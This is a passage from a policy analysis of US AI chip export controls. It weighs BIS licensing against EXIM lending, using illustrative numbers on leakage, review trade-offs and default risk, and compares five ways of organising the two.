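The second agency stops two unsafe deals and loses eight sound ones. Its review is worthwhile if an unsafe deal does at least four times as much harm as a lost sale. An unsafe deal probably does that much harm if it involves thousands of Nvidia's newest chips in a country with a smuggling problem, but probably not if it involves 50 older chips for a university.

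The percentages are invented and are based on the assumption that the two agencies make mistakes independently. EXIM looks for bad debts rather than smugglers, so it may catch fewer unsafe deals than BIS. If both agencies rely on the operator's own customer list, a false list will fool them both. Sharing a file saves time, but BIS should still inspect the building and EXIM should still read the accounts.

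### Would an offer make refusals easier to accept?

*The Closing Window to Win*, by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that export controls have bought the United States and its allies time to win over the world market. On this view, a government that refuses some sales should also have something to offer. The diffusion rule offered very little, and the America First Policy Institute complains that it needlessly alienated allies such as Portugal by ranking them below Britain.

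But Portugal did not need a loan. It presumably wanted the same treatment as Britain, which Washington could have given it at no cost. A loan to one company also does not compensate another that BIS has refused a licence. Loans with conditions can cause resentment too. IFP warns that importing countries may see American attempts at long-term partnership as coercive, and that talk of American "dominance" is poorly received abroad. An offer of finance might soften a refusal in a poor country whose government wants both the chips and the money, but there is little evidence either way, since Washington made its offer to Malaysia only in November.

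Supporters also hope that a country in debt to Washington will have less reason to deal with Beijing, but IFP's account of Indonesia suggests otherwise. Indonesia relies on the United States for security but on Chinese investment for infrastructure, including telecoms and undersea cables, and IFP thinks such countries have strong reasons to keep both options open. An EXIM loan ties only one company to one lender for about five years, so an Indonesian telecoms operator could buy Nvidia servers on American credit while a government ministry rented Huawei chips.

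EXIM could forbid Huawei equipment in the building it finances, but for a subsidy of $19 million it could hardly get a promise to keep that equipment out of the whole government. Similarly, Chinese finance for Ethiopia's telephone network did not stop the government from dismissing ZTE.

Opponents of combining licences and finance are right that a buyer may take the loan and still hedge by buying Chinese chips too, but this is a weak reason not to lend. A country that buys half its chips from each side buys more American chips than one that buys them all from Huawei. IFP similarly says that avoiding these markets would be a strategic error. Hedging becomes a security problem if the Chinese equipment shares a network with the American chips, and BIS can address that with a licence condition.

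### Promoter and gatekeeper

The Commerce Department both promotes AI exports and polices them. According to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), the department is setting up the centre as the "primary national gateway" for exporting American AI. The Commerce Secretary decides which packages serve the national interest, oversees BIS, which licenses the chips in them, and announces large deals such as Qatar's. He can take credit for a sale on the day he announces it, while smuggling may come to light years later, under another secretary.

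*An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, by the newsletter author consensusdrift, describes two forces that could distort the programme. "Commercial gravity" pulls companies towards easy markets where they would have sold anyway, and "political gravity" pulls officials towards deals that they or well-placed companies favour. Neither force requires anyone to break a rule. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, raises a related concern, that Washington will present sales as political wins when they would have happened without it.

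Commerce does not decide licences alone. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on remote access. The objection to Commerce's double role is therefore much weaker where the ordinary review applies. It still holds for some decisions, such as adding a company to the list of approved recipients in the Emirates, where Defense and Energy have no formal role.

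Priority review may also weaken scrutiny, depending on how BIS carries it out. If BIS only opens a consortium's file sooner, other applicants wait longer but the file gets the same scrutiny. Scrutiny falls if BIS shortens the 30 days that other departments have to object. Commerce has promised priority without saying which it means, and outsiders will find it hard to tell because licence files are confidential. Companies will probably push for the fastest review they can get, since IAPS counts faster licensing among the most valuable things the programme can offer.

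BIS would do better to adopt IFP's suggestion and speed up applications from companies whose packages meet basic security standards, such as customer checks, cybersecurity and measures against smuggling. Companies would then earn a quick review by making the sale safer, whereas the programme now gives priority to those that supply all five layers of technology or have a particular foreign deal in hand.

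A promoter can also misjudge demand. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, with strong backing from the American and Kenyan governments. IFP reports that construction had not begun by September 2025, partly because there were too few customers. This is an argument for leaving the credit decision with EXIM, because a lender has to ask who will rent the capacity, while an official who wants an announcement has little reason to.

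### Subsidised chips that leak

The America First Policy Institute, which supports the programme, also thinks that "American taxpayers should not bankroll computing power that is used by the PRC". It gives the example of a Chinese company that bought access to 2,304 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia in 2025. If those were B200s, their combined TPP was about 83 million, seven times the threshold in the November rule.

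Whether a loan increases leakage depends on what the buyer would have done without it. Suppose EXIM finances 10,000 chips in a country where 10% of chips normally reach forbidden users, and the loan's terms cut that to 4%.

| | Chips leaked without the loan | Chips leaked with the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer would have bought anyway | 1,000 | 400 |
| Buyer could not have bought | 0 | 400 |

The loan that adds nothing to exports prevents 600 chips from leaking, while the loan that creates a sale adds 400 leaked chips. These numbers are also invented, but the conflict is real, because the more exports a loan creates, the more leakage it causes. Lending to new buyers in risky countries could still be justified, since 400 leaked chips might be acceptable if another 9,600 are used lawfully. But that judgment requires weighing the leakage against the lawful use, which an agency that counts only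 exports won't do.

IFP partly addresses this problem by preferring cloud services that American companies run. The provider keeps the chips, checks its customers and can cut them off, whereas a buyer who owns the chips can use them however it likes until someone inspects. A poor country's government could then borrow to rent computing power instead of buying chips, but it would have less control over its data centre, and that control may be what it wanted.

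The fear that combining licences and finance will send scarce chips abroad is less convincing. EXIM has financed too little to matter so far, and even a large increase would be small compared with American demand. The America First Policy Institute wants EXIM and the DFC to reserve up to a quarter of their limits, about $75 billion, for the programme. Spread over six years, that would be $12.5 billion a year, or about 2% of what America's five largest builders of AI infrastructure planned to spend in 2026. If shortages got worse, BIS could require sellers to serve American customers first, as it already does for H200 sales to China.

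### When a licence problem becomes a bad debt

Lenders have a more immediate reason to care about licensing. *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a note on the November rule by the law firm Dechert, warns that export controls can affect a project's delivery schedule, customer income and collateral value. A data centre full of AI chips can have problems with all three at once.

Suppose that in November 2025 the Malaysian company borrowed $425 million from EXIM over five years at 6.26% to buy its $500 million cluster. Its customers have signed five-year contracts that bring in $140 million a year after running costs. A Chinese customer provides 40% of this income, and the Malaysian company has broken no rule by serving it.

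The Malaysian company makes its first repayment in November 2026 with $28 million to spare. That month the remote access rule takes effect and gives the company 90 days to get a licence for the Chinese customer. BIS refuses the licence, and the customer leaves. For simplicity, the table shows the customer's payments stopping at the start of the second year, with no new customer to replace it.

| Year | Loan payment due ($m) | Income ($m) | Left over or missing ($m) |
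|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111.6 | 140 | +28.4 |
| 2 | 106.3 | 84 | −22.3 |
| 3 | 101.0 | 84 | −17.0 |
| 4 | 95.6 | 84 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 90.3 | 84 | −6.3 |

Over four years the company is $57 million short. If it keeps the first year's surplus, it still needs about $29 million, which its owners or a new customer might provide.

EXIM could instead call a default at the end of the second year and seize the chips. The company would owe $340 million, and the cluster would be worth $245 million in an ordinary sale. But the National Law Review explains that the November rule requires a licence for transfers within Malaysia as well as shipments to it, unless the new owner has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. EXIM would therefore need permission from BIS to sell the chips to any other buyer, even one in Malaysia. If the shortage of eligible bidders cut the price by a fifth, to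 $196 million, EXIM would lose $144 million, not counting unpaid interest.

If EXIM seized the chips, it would turn a $57 million gap into a loss more than twice as large. Dechert advises lenders to match their remedies to the credit risk that results from a change. Here, EXIM would do better to stretch out the repayments while the company looks for another customer.

EXIM could charge for this risk if it were small enough. In today's money, it would earn about $23 million on the loan if nothing went wrong and lose about $138 million if it had to seize and sell the chips. A one-in-seven chance of that loss would reduce its expected profit to zero. Spreading the money over many data centres would help less than usual, because one new rule can affect all of them. For example, BIS added five countries to its licence requirement in a single day.

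A delay can also harm the company. If the repayment dates are fixed and the chips arrive six months late, the company earns $70 million in its first year but owes $112 million. The delay may also give its customers a right to cancel.

### What a lender can do about it

EXIM waits for the export licence before closing a loan, so it already avoids the simplest version of the problem, a licence refusal before the chips ship. It should also wait for the licence before lending any money for the building that will house the chips.

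But a licence granted in 2026 does not protect a loan that runs until 2031, because the rules can change. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The planned data centre in El Salvador does not appear to need a licence now, but a lender has to allow for the possibility that replacement chips will need one. BIS's guidance of May 2026 also made planning difficult, because it let law-abiding data centres go on using the chips they had "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

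The lender can limit what it stands to lose. In the Malaysian example, the first payment takes 80% of the company's income. If customers that might need a licence provide no more than the other 20%, the company can lose all of them and still make that payment. Dechert also recommends that lenders get a right to information when customers, ownership or uses change. It says companies should settle early who will apply for a licence, because the right applicant isn't always obvious.

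No contract can solve the remaining problem, which is that the lender and the regulator belong to the same government. On EXIM's figures for September 2025, a default on $340 million would have raised its default rate to about 2%. At that rate, its charter caps its lending at the amount then outstanding, so EXIM could make new loans only as borrowers repaid old ones. A BIS official who knows this might let the Chinese customer stay. Arguably the official should, if stopping a single customer from renting some chips would cost taxpayers $144 million. But Washington should make that calculation before it lends, because afterwards each refusal by BIS also threatens EXIM's ability to make new loans.

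This weighs against giving one office both decisions, because an official who refused the licence would then also have to explain the bad loan. But it is a weak reason to avoid using both instruments, because private lenders face the same licence risk. If EXIM stayed out, a private bank would bear the loss or, like the banks behind Zankore's loan, wait for BIS's decision.

### Five ways to organise it

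| Design | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licences alone | Risky buyers with money | Leaves poor buyers to Chinese lenders |
| Finance alone | Trusted buyers without money | The lender's hold ends with the loan |
| Separate agencies, licence first | Large deals with risky buyers that need money | Slow, and loses some sound deals |
| One office for both | Small, standard deals | Nobody independent checks its mistakes |
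| Licence-free access for allies | Trusted countries that control exports well | Hard to take back |

Licences alone are enough in the Gulf, where buyers can pay and American companies are already building. IFP advises against spending public money there or in the European Union. EXIM's July framework with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, for up to $15 billion, conflicts with that advice.

Finance alone makes sense when the buyer is trustworthy, no private bank will lend, and the number of chips is small enough that a leak would do little harm. The think tank CNAS (2025) wants public money to go only to strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver, which would rule out most rich buyers. Without a licence, the loan contract would have to contain all the security terms, which would normally lapse when the borrower repaid. This doesn't matter much for a cluster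 of 200 chips that will be out of date by then.

Separate agencies are the better choice for licensing and financing a large data centre in Indonesia or Egypt, because the buyer needs the money, the chips are worth stealing, and a leak probably does more than four times as much harm as a lost sale. Separation works only if BIS decides first and each agency collects some of its own evidence. Officials also have to meet their deadlines, because a Chinese bank may offer finance in less than 120 days.

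A single office is attractive for small deals, where the harm from a leak may not justify two full reviews. A hospital that wants 50 older chips and a $2 million loan could fill in one form and get one answer. The America First Policy Institute would instead use a combined process mainly for the riskiest countries, because American companies would run the whole package there and could watch for diversion. But Commerce would then be deciding the most dangerous sales through a programme meant to increase sales.

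Licence-free access costs the least to run and addresses friendly countries' resentment at being ranked. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping country tiers after the diffusion rule, but treating major partners such as India, Israel and Poland better and using chips to strike deals with unaligned countries. The case for exempting partners has since grown stronger because the November rule on remote access applies to data centres everywhere. A Polish data centre that needs no licence for its chips still needs one to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company.

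A licence exemption is hard to withdraw from a friendly government without a quarrel, so it suits countries whose export controls already work well. An exemption can also weaken the US bargaining position, as it did with the Emirates. A lender would face less licence risk in an exempt country, but companies there can usually borrow from private banks.
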